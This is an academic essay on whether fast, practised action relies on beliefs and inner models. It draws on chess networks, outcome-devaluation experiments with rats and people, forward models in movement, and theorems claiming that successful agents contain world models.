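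The networks also show why a quick response need not be simple. One pass is a sequence of stages, each of which performs many operations at once and can use the results of the stage before. The time a pass takes depends on the hardware, so the same calculation might take a computer a fraction of a second and a person with a pencil many years. Brains are much slower than computers at each step. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated that a brain has time for about a hundred successive steps in a response that takes half a second. That is few for an ordinary computer program, but more than the fifteen layers of Leela's network. Layers and neurons are too different to compare exactly, but if a person can't look ahead in half a second, the reason is clearly not a lack of time for successive steps.

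A network with a fixed number of layers can still use them differently. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of whatever rating the user sets. He changed the rating from 700 to 2500 and changed nothing else. At each setting, he switched off the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares, one at a time to see which ones mattered. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered most tended to be deeper in the network. For moves that attack the king and queen together, the average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, out of eight.

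The shift between layers when the network imitates stronger players does not show that it looks further ahead. Litman found the same shift, though a smaller one, for quiet moves and even for blunders, and it was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one. The layers that contribute most to the network's choice of move can therefore change while the time it takes stays the same, and neither that time nor the depth of those layers shows how many moves ahead it is looking.

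None of this means that Leela's network has beliefs. As far as anyone has shown, it uses information about a future move only to choose and evaluate moves. A person who sees a checkmate coming can also use that information for other purposes, such as warning a friend or deciding to leave early for the train.

### A test with a new rule

An experimenter could test whether beliefs guide fast action by changing what people believe just before they act, in a task where neither practice nor the look of the situation could produce the right response. Chess would suit this well. A player who has no legal move but is not in check is in *stalemate*, and the game is a draw, so strong players have learned to avoid stalemate when they are winning. Suppose an experimenter tells them that from now on, putting the opponent in stalemate wins the game. They then play at five seconds a move, perhaps while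 adding up numbers as Kaplan did, so that they have little chance to deliberate.

If the players begin to aim for stalemate in the first few games, their belief about the new rule is guiding moves that Dreyfus would call intuitive. He could reply, as with the driver's radio report, that the news had changed how things looked to them. But a single sentence would then have to change how thousands of positions they had never seen looked, each in the way the new rule required. If the players go on avoiding stalemate at five seconds a move but aim for it when they have a minute, he would be right that training overrides what people know at high speed. The test wouldn't work on Leela's network, because its only input is the position on the board, and someone would have to retrain it under the new rule.

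The result with people might well lie in between. Players might take a stalemate one move away but fail to steer towards one five moves away. The experimenter could then vary the time for each move and measure how long players need, at each distance, before the new rule affects their choices.

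## Whether practised action is habit or still serves a goal

Someone whose firm has moved may set off for work one morning and follow the familiar roads to the old office, even though they have no wish to be there. Psychologists call a response a *habit* if the situation triggers it whether or not the person still wants the result. They call an action *goal-directed* if the person does it because of what they expect it to bring about and how much they want that now. An observer can't tell the two apart while the result is still worth having, so nobody watching this person before the move could have known whether they drove to the office out of habit or because they wanted to get to work.

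### Making the reward worthless

To tell habit from goal-directed action, experimenters take away the value of the action's result. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard test, *outcome devaluation*, with rats (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it has eaten some. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

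Suppose the rat now presses the lever less than a rat that still likes the pellets. It has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so it can't have learned to press less from the results of pressing. It must be combining what it learned at the lever, that pressing brings these pellets, with what it learned elsewhere, that it dislikes them.

The test would not show whether pressing was a habit or served a goal if the lever still delivered pellets. The rat would press, get a pellet that disgusted it, and press less often afterwards. This would happen even if pressing were a habit, because bad results weaken habits.

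### Two ways to value a lever

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described habit and goal-directed control as two ways of working out what an action is worth. Both are simple for a single action such as pressing a lever.

A *cached* value is a running average of how well the action has turned out. After each press, the animal updates it:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Q is the value of pressing, r is the reward that the press just produced, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The animal stores only Q, which contains no information about what the reward was.

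A *model-based* value is one that the animal works out when it has to choose, from the outcomes it predicts:

V(press) = Σ P(o | press) × U(o)

For each possible outcome, the animal multiplies the probability that pressing will produce that outcome by how much the animal wants it now, then adds up the results.

Suppose every press brings a pellet worth 10 units, and the rat could instead groom itself, which is worth 2. After long training, Q is about 10 and V is 1 × 10 = 10, so the rat presses whichever one it uses. Then the pellets make it ill, and their value drops to 0. V immediately becomes 1 × 0 = 0, so a rat that uses V grooms. Q is still about 10, because only a press can change it and the rat hasn't pressed since, so a rat that uses Q keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the pellets.

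The formulas also show why the test must be run without reward. Suppose a second lever gives a different kind of pellet that is still worth 10, and α is 0.1. The table gives the cached value of each lever after it has been pressed a given number of times.

| Presses in the test | Devalued lever, with or without pellets | Other lever, without pellets | Other lever, with pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
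| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

If the levers deliver pellets, their cached values diverge even in a rat that doesn't know what either lever produces. If they deliver nothing, both values fall at the same rate, so a rat that prefers the second lever from the start must be predicting which pellets each lever brings.

Cached values resemble Dreyfus's account of practice, in which success strengthens a response and failure inhibits it. If an expert's skill consisted only of responses strengthened this way, the expert should keep making them for a while after the result had lost its value.

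Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain can estimate an action's value by predicting its outcomes or by using a value cached from past trials, and that it relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Prediction makes good use of a little experience, while a cached value becomes reliable only after many trials but then takes almost no effort to use. This would explain why long practice might turn a goal-directed action into a habit.

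### Rats that stop and rats that carry on

In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment, rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. In a test without reward, the rats that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed the lever less than the other group did. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general can't explain the difference.

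A year later, Adams found that the effect of devaluation depended on how much the rats had practised. Rats that had earned a hundred pellets pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats that had earned five hundred pressed about as much as if the pellets had not been devalued.

Brain damage can also separate habits from goal-directed actions. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after long training, while damage to the inner part makes habits appear early. This is good evidence that habits are more than weak or careless goal-directed actions, at least in rats.

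But long practice doesn't always produce a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Eric Garr and colleagues found the same in 2021 with rats whose supply of food depended on how many times they pressed. So the number of repetitions can't be the only thing that determines whether an action becomes a habit.

### Criteria for belief and desire in animals

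Heyes and Dickinson (1990) used tests of this kind to decide when an animal acts on beliefs and desires. They needed evidence of both because we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa (Bennett 1991, *How to read minds in behavior*). A dog waiting at the front door may want to go out, or it may think its owner is about to come in.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their proposal that an action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it comes from a rational interaction between a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. Devaluing the result tests for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes what the action causes and sees whether the animal adjusts.

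One way to do this is an *omission schedule*, on which the animal gets food only if it does not respond. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and that pecked at the signal. The experimenter then made any peck cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and eventually stopped. The food then came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

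The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might reasonably keep believing that approaching food works if it sometimes did. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks got food on about 30 per cent of trials even though they had to move away from the bowl to reach it. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this objection gets the pigeon's history wrong, because its pecking recovered after trials when it got food without pecking. A bird that believed pecking brought food would have had less reason to peck after those trials.

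The pigeon's pecking looks as purposeful as the rat's pressing. Heyes and Dickinson expect this, because evolution fits even unthinking behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings. We can find out whether the animal itself is being rational only by putting it where the usual response no longer works. Experiments of this kind can test for the difference Dennett draws between the termites and Gaudí.

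An animal that acts for a goal can also fail the test. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson trained hungry rats and then made them thirsty. The thirsty rats worked harder for sugar solution than for dry pellets only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might have concluded that the other rats had no desires, when they had not yet learned what was good to have when thirsty.

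By these criteria, a rat that presses a lever may be acting on a belief and a desire after moderate training but may no longer be doing so after five hundred pellets. The criteria therefore apply to particular actions, and an animal that has beliefs and desires need not act on them every time. They also require much less than McDowell does, and they fit Hurley's view in *Making sense of animals* that an animal's reasons can be tied to one context.

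### Whether longer practice makes people's actions habitual

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the same effect of practice in people. Thirty-one participants learned to press keys for two different snacks when they saw certain pictures. Some trained for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it and went back to the keys. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

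De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that longer training makes people's responses more habitual, and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed a left or right pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. The students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal they no longer needed. Thirty-three trials is very little compared with years of driving, so this result alone would cast little doubt on the effect of long training. But two of the five experiments used Tricomi's own task, with three days of training, and they also failed to show the effect.

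Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of longer training. In both studies, most participants, including those who had trained for only a day, hardly changed how much they pressed. The teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days of training make no difference.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they may have been saving it for later. They may also have been bored, or have thought that a good participant collects as much as possible. In all these cases they would have been pursuing a goal, though not one the experimenters had in mind.

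To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money. They trained 55 students for two blocks and another 52 for twelve blocks over three days, then announced that one of the two prizes would now cost the students money. Both groups pressed much less for that prize, and the length of training made no reliable difference to the size of the drop. About two thirds of the students clearly adjusted, 40 of the 52 with longer training and 31 of the 55 with shorter training, so practice, if anything, went with more flexibility.

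The students who adjusted less also tended to dislike the devalued prize less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations, about 0.20 and 0.28, in Pool's and Gera's data. These correlations are too small to show that a remaining desire for the prize explains every apparent habit. The new experiment also changed two things at once, using money instead of food and devaluing it with an announcement instead of a meal. Still, it is strong evidence that a day of practice at the keyboard is not enough to make most people press regardless of the result.

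Stress has not reliably produced habits either. Pool's team found more habit-like pressing in people who reported more stress, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) reports no shift towards habit after acute stress, in an experiment that removed the rewards by telling people they could no longer win or lose points.

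### Old responses under time pressure

Perhaps people do form habits in these experiments but have enough time to overrule them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarises their experiment. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while another stopped once they had learned the keys, after about 40 trials on average. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had to answer quickly, the group that had practised longer pressed the old key more often than the other group, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

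Several other teams have since found that people make old responses under time pressure, and make them less often when they have longer to prepare. This is the best evidence so far that practice can lead people to respond before they use what they now know. But it isn't evidence that they respond regardless of the outcome, because no outcome had lost its value and everyone still wanted to press the right key. Someone who presses the old key may be relying on an outdated belief about which key is right, because that belief comes to mind sooner than the new one. Eike Buabang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2023.

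*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. Participants played a game in which a character called Sam contacted organisations by telephone or bicycle, and each organisation led to either meeting people or seeing nature. Everyone practised for 1,440 trials over six days. Some participants then learned that two of the organisations now wanted the opposite method of contact. The others learned that Sam was bored with one of the two outcomes, and that they should stop contacting the organisations that led to it. On each trial, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

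When they had less than half a second to respond, the participants whose instructions had changed were right on 89 per cent of trials with the old method and 64 per cent with the new one. The gap narrowed when they had more time. The participants who had to avoid a worthless outcome did much better. Even with less than half a second, they held back on about 83 per cent of the trials that led to it, compared with about 22 per cent of those that led to the outcome Sam still enjoyed. More time helped them only slightly.

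After six days of practice, the value of an outcome still affected responses that people had less than half a second to prepare. But they may not have considered the outcome in that time, because they could have worked out beforehand which two buildings on the screen to ignore. The experiment also can't show what effect the practice had, because no group practised only briefly.

Stopping a practised response may also be easier than switching to a different one. In 2025, Yue Du and Adrian Haith found that longer practice made people worse at withholding a response only when it relied on something they had known long before the experiment, such as the pairing of A with 1 and B with 2. Habits formed over years may behave differently from those formed in a week in the laboratory.

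*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) suggests that goals can influence habits even when people have only 600 milliseconds to respond. How strongly a practised sequence influenced people's responses depended on how often they had repeated it. But at least half of them also seemed to adjust that influence according to whether the sequence agreed with their current goal. If so, a habit is less like a reflex than the contrast with goal-directed action implies.

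### Whether human learning is itself propositional

Most of these researchers assume that practice forms links, either between a situation and a response or between an action and its outcome. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, reject this assumption for people. They hold that someone who learns that a tone signals a shock forms a belief by reasoning, with help from unconscious memory and perception processes. A belief includes how two things are related, such as whether the tone signals the shock or prevents it, while a link only makes the thought of one bring up the thought of the other.

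Some of their best evidence comes from instructions. In 1937, Stuart Cook and Robert Harris told people that a shock would follow a signal, and their skin reacted to the signal even though they had never experienced the two together. In 1970, D. M. Colgan found that a learned reaction could disappear when people were told that no more shocks would follow. Both results are hard to explain if links form only through repeated experience.

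In 2003, Peter Lovibond gave people shocks after two signals that appeared together, and then showed them that one of the signals was harmless by itself. They became more afraid of the other, as if they had reasoned that one of the two must bring the shock and had ruled out the harmless one. They reacted in much the same way when he told them that the signal was harmless instead of showing them. People apparently use what they are told and what they experience in the same inference, which is easy to explain if both produce beliefs.

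These experiments show that a belief can produce or remove a reaction that looks like simple conditioning. They don't show that every such reaction comes from a belief, since experience might also form links through a separate process. Pierre Perruchet's 1985 experiment is the hardest evidence for Mitchell and colleagues to explain. A puff of air to the eye followed a tone on a random half of the trials. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next tone to bring no puff, as gamblers expect a run of red to end. Yet they were more likely to blink at the tone. If the blink depended on what they believed would happen, it should have become less likely.

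Mitchell and colleagues could say that a run of puffs makes the eyelid more sensitive, whatever the person has learned about the tone. That would explain the blinks without assuming links, but researchers would have to test it by giving people runs of puffs without the tone. Even if Perruchet's result does show a link at work, it concerns a protective reflex, so it would be weak evidence that driving or playing tennis depends on links alone.

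*A one-system theory that is not propositional*, a commentary published alongside the article, raises a different objection. It argues that reasoning needs some basis, which a network of links could plausibly provide, so the two theories may describe the same learning at different levels. Beer's simulated agent, which had two correct descriptions, shows that this is possible. In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, Mitchell and colleagues answer their critics by challenging those who believe in two systems to describe those systems precisely enough to test. The demand is fair, but it doesn't apply to the commentary's suggestion, which needs only one system.

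If human learning is propositional, a practised response in Hardwick's experiment could come from a belief that has become very quick to retrieve. Its speed would then not be evidence that the response no longer depends on belief.

### What sensitivity to outcomes leaves open

A rat trained to press a lever for pellets may stop pressing after the pellets make it ill. It became ill away from the lever and gets no pellets during the test, so it must have kept from training a link between pressing and those particular pellets. This link guides the rat's behaviour, and it is wrong during the test because pressing no longer produces pellets. By the usual definition, something that guides behaviour and can be wrong is a representation. The link is also a very small world model, since it predicts the effect of a possible action.

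The rat could press less without any belief about cause and effect. Perhaps the sight of the lever starts it towards pressing, this brings the pellets to mind, and the pellets now disgust it. Heyes and Dickinson therefore ask for separate evidence that the animal is sensitive to what its action causes. An animal could pass both tests and still be unable to use what it knows for any other purpose. *Two kinds of purposive action* argues that no single model of explanation fits every purposive action, so showing that the rat acts for a purpose does not settle whether it reasons in anything like the way humans do.

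Hutto and Myin can accept that the rat is directed at its food. They would say that its history with the lever and its later illness have changed what it is ready to do, and that in the test this readiness does not match what the lever now does but is not false. This view is consistent, but they would still have to explain how an illness in one place changes a response in another, and why it changes only the response that used to produce those pellets. The driver's early braking after the radio report raises the same difficulty.

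A habit may still involve representation, because the devaluation test shows only whether an animal predicts a particular outcome, not whether it represents anything at all. For example, the cached value of pressing a lever can be 10 when the pellets are worth nothing. On Bechtel's account, this value misrepresents how good pressing is.

With skilled people, the result also depends on which part of the action we test. Suppose a driver hears that a meeting is cancelled and turns back. This shows that the journey was goal-directed, but the driver changes gear on the way home exactly as before. To test whether the gear changes are also goal-directed, we would have to make them pointless, for example by lending the driver an automatic car. The driver might still choose where to go for good reasons but keep reaching for the clutch out of habit.

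## Whether acting on what is absent requires an inner model

A driver whose left foot reaches for the clutch in an automatic car need not be thinking about clutches. The foot moves out of habit, whether or not there is a clutch pedal there. A driver who fills the tank tonight because the petrol stations will be shut tomorrow is doing something different. This driver cannot see tomorrow's closure, but would have gone straight home if the stations were going to open as usual.

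In *Doing without representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio used cases like this against roboticists such as Brooks. They granted that some creatures can respond directly to their surroundings, but argued that some tasks are *representation-hungry* because the surroundings don't supply enough to guide behaviour. Some of these tasks involve something absent, such as a childhood home or a holiday that may never happen. Others involve an abstract category whose members have little physically in common, such as the Pope's belongings, which might include a ring, a car and a pair of shoes. In *Being There* (1997), Clark argued that a system could hardly reason about such a category unless its varied members first produced a common inner state.

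### A choice after ten seconds

Suppose a light comes on at random to the left or right of a hungry animal, and the food is always on the side of the light. Ten seconds after the light goes off, a barrier lifts and the animal has to choose between two sides that now look and smell the same.

An animal that responds only to what it senses when the barrier lifts gets the same input whichever light came on. If it goes left with probability p, its chance of finding the food is

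½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. An animal whose state still differs according to which light came on can be right every time. Since there were two equally likely lights, it has to retain only one bit. If the retained state flips by accident on one trial in ten, the animal will be right 90 per cent of the time.

That state stands for the side the food is on and guides the animal there, and it is wrong if an experimenter moves the food during the delay. This makes it a representation by the usual definition, though Hutto and Myin would call it a lasting readiness to go left and deny that it has content. It is not a world model, because an animal could go left whenever it is in this state without being able to predict what would happen if it went right.

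The bit need not be stored in the brain. In 1913 the psychologist Walter Hunter ran a similar experiment with three doors. His rats and dogs generally succeeded only if they kept their head or body pointing towards the correct door during the delay, while raccoons and children could turn away and still choose correctly. An animal could also scratch the ground on the side where the light appeared and later walk to the scratch. It would then choose correctly every time by responding to present input alone, because the scene would differ depending on which light had come on.

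The scratch guides the animal and can mislead it, so it fails to be a representation only because it isn't an inner state. An animal that stores the bit in its posture loses it if it has to run from a hawk, and one that stores it in a scratch can't use it from somewhere else. A record in the brain can remain available in both cases. But the 50 per cent limit by itself shows only that something must preserve a record of the light, which could be outside the head.

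### Whether absence makes a difference

Degenaar and Myin argue in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014) that the absence of a target is not in itself a reason to posit representations. They imagine someone who has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years. After the sideboard is removed, she still walks the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off. If she wasn't representing the sideboard while it was there, removing it can't have made her start doing so.

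This is right, but the case is like that of the driver and the clutch. Degenaar and Myin expect the objection that avoiding a sideboard doesn't normally involve anything absent, so they turn to mental imagery, which does. Many theories hold that imagining something partly re-enacts what we do when we see it. Imagining and seeing involve many of the same brain areas. People who picture a scene make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the picture. Someone who thinks that seeing involves no representations can therefore say the same about imagining.

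In the delayed choice, however, the animal can head towards the light without retaining anything while it is on, but something has to preserve the information once it has gone off. Degenaar and Myin can reply that preserving information isn't the same as representing, and that we still need a theory of what representation is. They also point out that thinking about an absent thing doesn't, by definition, require an item in the brain that stands for it. If it did, no discovery about the brain could count for or against the claim that there is such an item.

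Degenaar and Myin answer Clark's argument about abstract categories with the example of a piece of iron, which moves if someone pushes it, blows on it or attracts it with a magnet. These different causes have a common effect, but the movement doesn't represent them, so a common effect is not enough for representation. However, Clark's common state also affects further reasoning, which the iron's movement does not. For example, a guard with orders to let nobody touch the Pope's belongings would stop guarding a ring on hearing that the Pope had given it away. Degenaar and Myin accept that such a wider role might justify talk of representation, but say that this would be a separate argument. For thinking that requires language, they suggest only that people might learn it with public symbols and later do it without any symbols, outer or inner.

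### Routines and new plans

In *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018) try to explain how people deal with absent things. One of their examples is a man at work who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. He can't see the train, but he can see his watch, his office door and the road to the station when he needs them. The long activity of getting home shapes shorter ones, such as checking the time and locking up. On their view, he deals with the absent train by fitting these nested activities to his surroundings, and never has to reason about the train in isolation from them.

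Kiverstein and Rietveld treat memory in a similar way. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro described revisiting his childhood home in imagination, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that he is pretending to look round the house, with the same readiness for action he would have if he were there. Critics object that Shapiro needs an inner model to stand in for the absent house. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that his trained readiness already corresponds to what such places offer, and that re-enacting a process that involves no representations doesn't create any.

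But they also define a representation as a state that stands in for something in its absence and can be wrong about it, and they allow that someone may remember a house's green walls as blue. The house may have been demolished years ago, so the mistake must come from something the person has retained. Calling this a readiness for action describes what kind of state it is, but doesn't rule out that it stands in for the house.

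New plans are harder for them to explain. Suppose the commuter hears at three o'clock that the police will close the bridge to the station at five. He could leave by half past four or take another bridge that he has never used on this journey. He decides to leave early because the other route would take too long. His watch shows half past four every afternoon, but until today this hasn't been a reason to leave.

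Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that the news is part of the commuter's surroundings and changes which possibilities attract him. They also suggest that people discover new possibilities by exploring, as in play. This is plausible for a designer who pushes cardboard furniture round a model room until she sees an arrangement she likes. But the commuter has to choose a route before trying either, and the same news would lead him to a different plan if he were meeting someone on this side of the river. Saying that his readiness changes appropriately each time only describes what needs explaining. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that their remarks on creative imagination and abstract thought are brief and need more work.

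Some animals can also put familiar steps together in a new order. In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on problems in which they had to use one tool to get another. Each stage was out of sight of the others, and the crows had to avoid useless tools or apparatus. Crows that solved these problems must have remembered where things were and what they could do with them, so what was in view at each moment can't fully explain their behaviour. They had experience of the separate steps, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have invented them.

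### Predicting the result of a movement

Many movement researchers think that people need a model even to reach for things they can see, because information from the senses arrives late. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a hand moving at a metre a second is ten centimetres further on by the time the signal of its position reaches the brain.

Suppose a hand is 10 centimetres from a cup, and at each step a controller moves it by the whole distance indicated by the sensory signal. If the signal is two steps old, the hand reaches the cup on the first step, but the signal still indicates 10 centimetres for the next two steps. The controller therefore moves the hand another 10 centimetres each time, which leaves it 20 centimetres beyond the cup. Smaller corrections would avoid this but would take longer.

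A *forward model* solves the problem by predicting the result of a command. Here it can be very simple:

predicted distance = last reported distance − movements commanded since then

After the first step this gives 10 − 10 = 0, so the controller stops although the senses still report a gap.

Some of the evidence that people make such predictions comes from how they hold things. In 1997 Randall Flanagan and Alan Wing found that when people moved an object held between finger and thumb, their grip tightened without delay as the movement produced more force. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people tickle their own palm through a robot. The touch felt more ticklish when the robot delayed it by a fraction of a second, as we would expect if the brain normally predicts the touch and reduces the sensation.

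But an animal or machine can anticipate something without making a separate prediction. The brain may simply have learned to send matching commands to the arm and the fingers. The controller in the example could also be built so that each movement briefly weakens the next two, and the hand would then stop at the cup in the same way. Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey argued in 2010 that coupling between a creature and its surroundings can account for anticipation without an inner model. One of their examples uses a result by the physicist Henning Voss about two coupled systems:

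dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + K(x − y(t − τ))

The second system compares the first system's present state, x, with its own state, y, from a time τ earlier. K sets how strongly the difference affects the second system. For suitable values of K and τ, y comes to match the value x will have a time τ later. No part of the second system makes a forecast for another part to use. However, the function f appears in both equations, so the second system anticipates the first partly by sharing its dynamics, which comes close to containing a model of it.

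Matching commands also can't easily explain a 2003 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, in which people moved an object that pushed back on the hand in an unfamiliar way. They soon learned to match their grip to the forces their movements would produce, but took much longer to learn to move the object along the path they wanted. They could apparently predict what a command would do before they knew which command to give. This is good evidence for forward models in the control of movement. Such a model is a small world model, and it is a representation because it can be wrong about how heavy a cup is. But it predicts only a moment ahead, and its presence doesn't show that anyone is reasoning with propositions.

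### What the good regulator theorem proves

Some theorists have tried to prove that any successful agent must have a model. The best-known attempt is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to each. The state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

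H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

P(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy without unnecessary complexity makes the same response whenever the system is in the same state. For example, a heating system might be set to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in hot weather. Conant and Ashby count this matching of responses to states as a model of the weather.

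This is much less than the title of their article suggests. Suppose a building is so well insulated that, with the heating off, it stays at the same temperature in any weather. The simplest successful regulator leaves the heating off, and its "model" of the weather has the same entry for every state. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a comfortable temperature either, because a building that is always at 40 degrees has an entropy of zero. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out that Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly.

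John Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that the theorem's proof shows only that the best regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then responds to it. The regulator needn't actually work out the state. Wentworth's own version adds a condition under which the regulator does have to construct a model. Roughly, it must store a summary of its observations before learning which of many goals it will have to pursue, so it can't keep only the information that one response requires.

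### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also start from agents with many goals. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two possible actions and always sees the whole state. The chance that an action leads to a particular next state depends only on the present state and the action, and stays the same over time. The agent's goal and everything that has happened so far fully determine which action it chooses.

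A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of these is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this one succeeds at least 54 per cent of the time. Suppose that this holds for every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1. Then someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error no greater than

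√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the maximum error in the estimate of P is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for goals of depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals P to within 0.11 if it maintains that rate up to depth 451.

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible sub-goals. Suppose each push has a 70 per cent chance of opening a stiff door, and a robot will push it ten times. A competent robot will choose to aim for "more than six openings" over "six or fewer", but "seven or fewer" over "more than seven". An observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from these choices that a push opens it about 70 per cent of the time.

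The formula isn't useful for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents that must achieve their goals with their next action. Even perfect choices by such an agent put no limits on any of these probabilities. A robot that presses the left button to turn on a light may show that the left button is at least as likely to work as the right one, but either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with only immediate goals therefore doesn't need a world model, though it might have one. This fits the governor and a fielder who keeps the ball's image rising steadily, since both can succeed by making the right correction now.

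Real agents seldom meet these conditions exactly. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply, but the researchers could still recover fairly accurate models of this world from agents that did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and shows that goals made up of only two different sub-goals are enough.

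### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every successful regulator, however simple its goal. The result assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance, but the agent need not see all of its surroundings. An observer decides which combined states of agent and surroundings count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of these good states that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they enter it.

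A thermostat controls the heater in a room that warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20. The room and heater therefore cycle through four combined states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. If an observer counts temperatures from 19 to 25 as good, the thermostat is a good regulator.

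Virgo and colleagues interpret an agent's state as a belief that its surroundings are in one of the states that can occur with it. The thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 when it is off. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 20 or 21 and then heated it by a degree would expect 21 or 22. If the sensor then showed 22, the person would conclude that the room was at 22, and the thermostat switches to "21 or 22", which includes that temperature. If the sensor showed 21, the person would know the exact temperature, while the thermostat goes back to "20 or 21". The theorem allows an agent to forget information in this way. It states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

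This makes it easy to have a model. A doorstop has only one state, and its "belief" is always that its surroundings are in one of the acceptable states. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes as clues rule out suspects. The animal in the delayed choice falls in between, with a belief that changes between "left" and "right". They conclude that a model belongs partly to the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and how to interpret its states. But these choices are limited, because the agent's behaviour has to fit them.

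### Whether the agent uses the model

Neither of these newer theorems shows that an agent uses the model someone else can find in its behaviour, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A robot in their world of 20 states could look up every action in an enormous table, with an entry for each goal and history. If the table is good enough, an observer can work out from it how likely the stiff door is to open. But the robot never uses that probability, and nothing in the robot has to represent it.

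In practice nobody could build the table. Even before we count the histories, there are more than 600 billion ordered lists of ten different states to visit out of the 20. An agent that copes with so many goals must work out most of its actions from something much more compact. A model is the obvious candidate, though the theorem doesn't rule out others.

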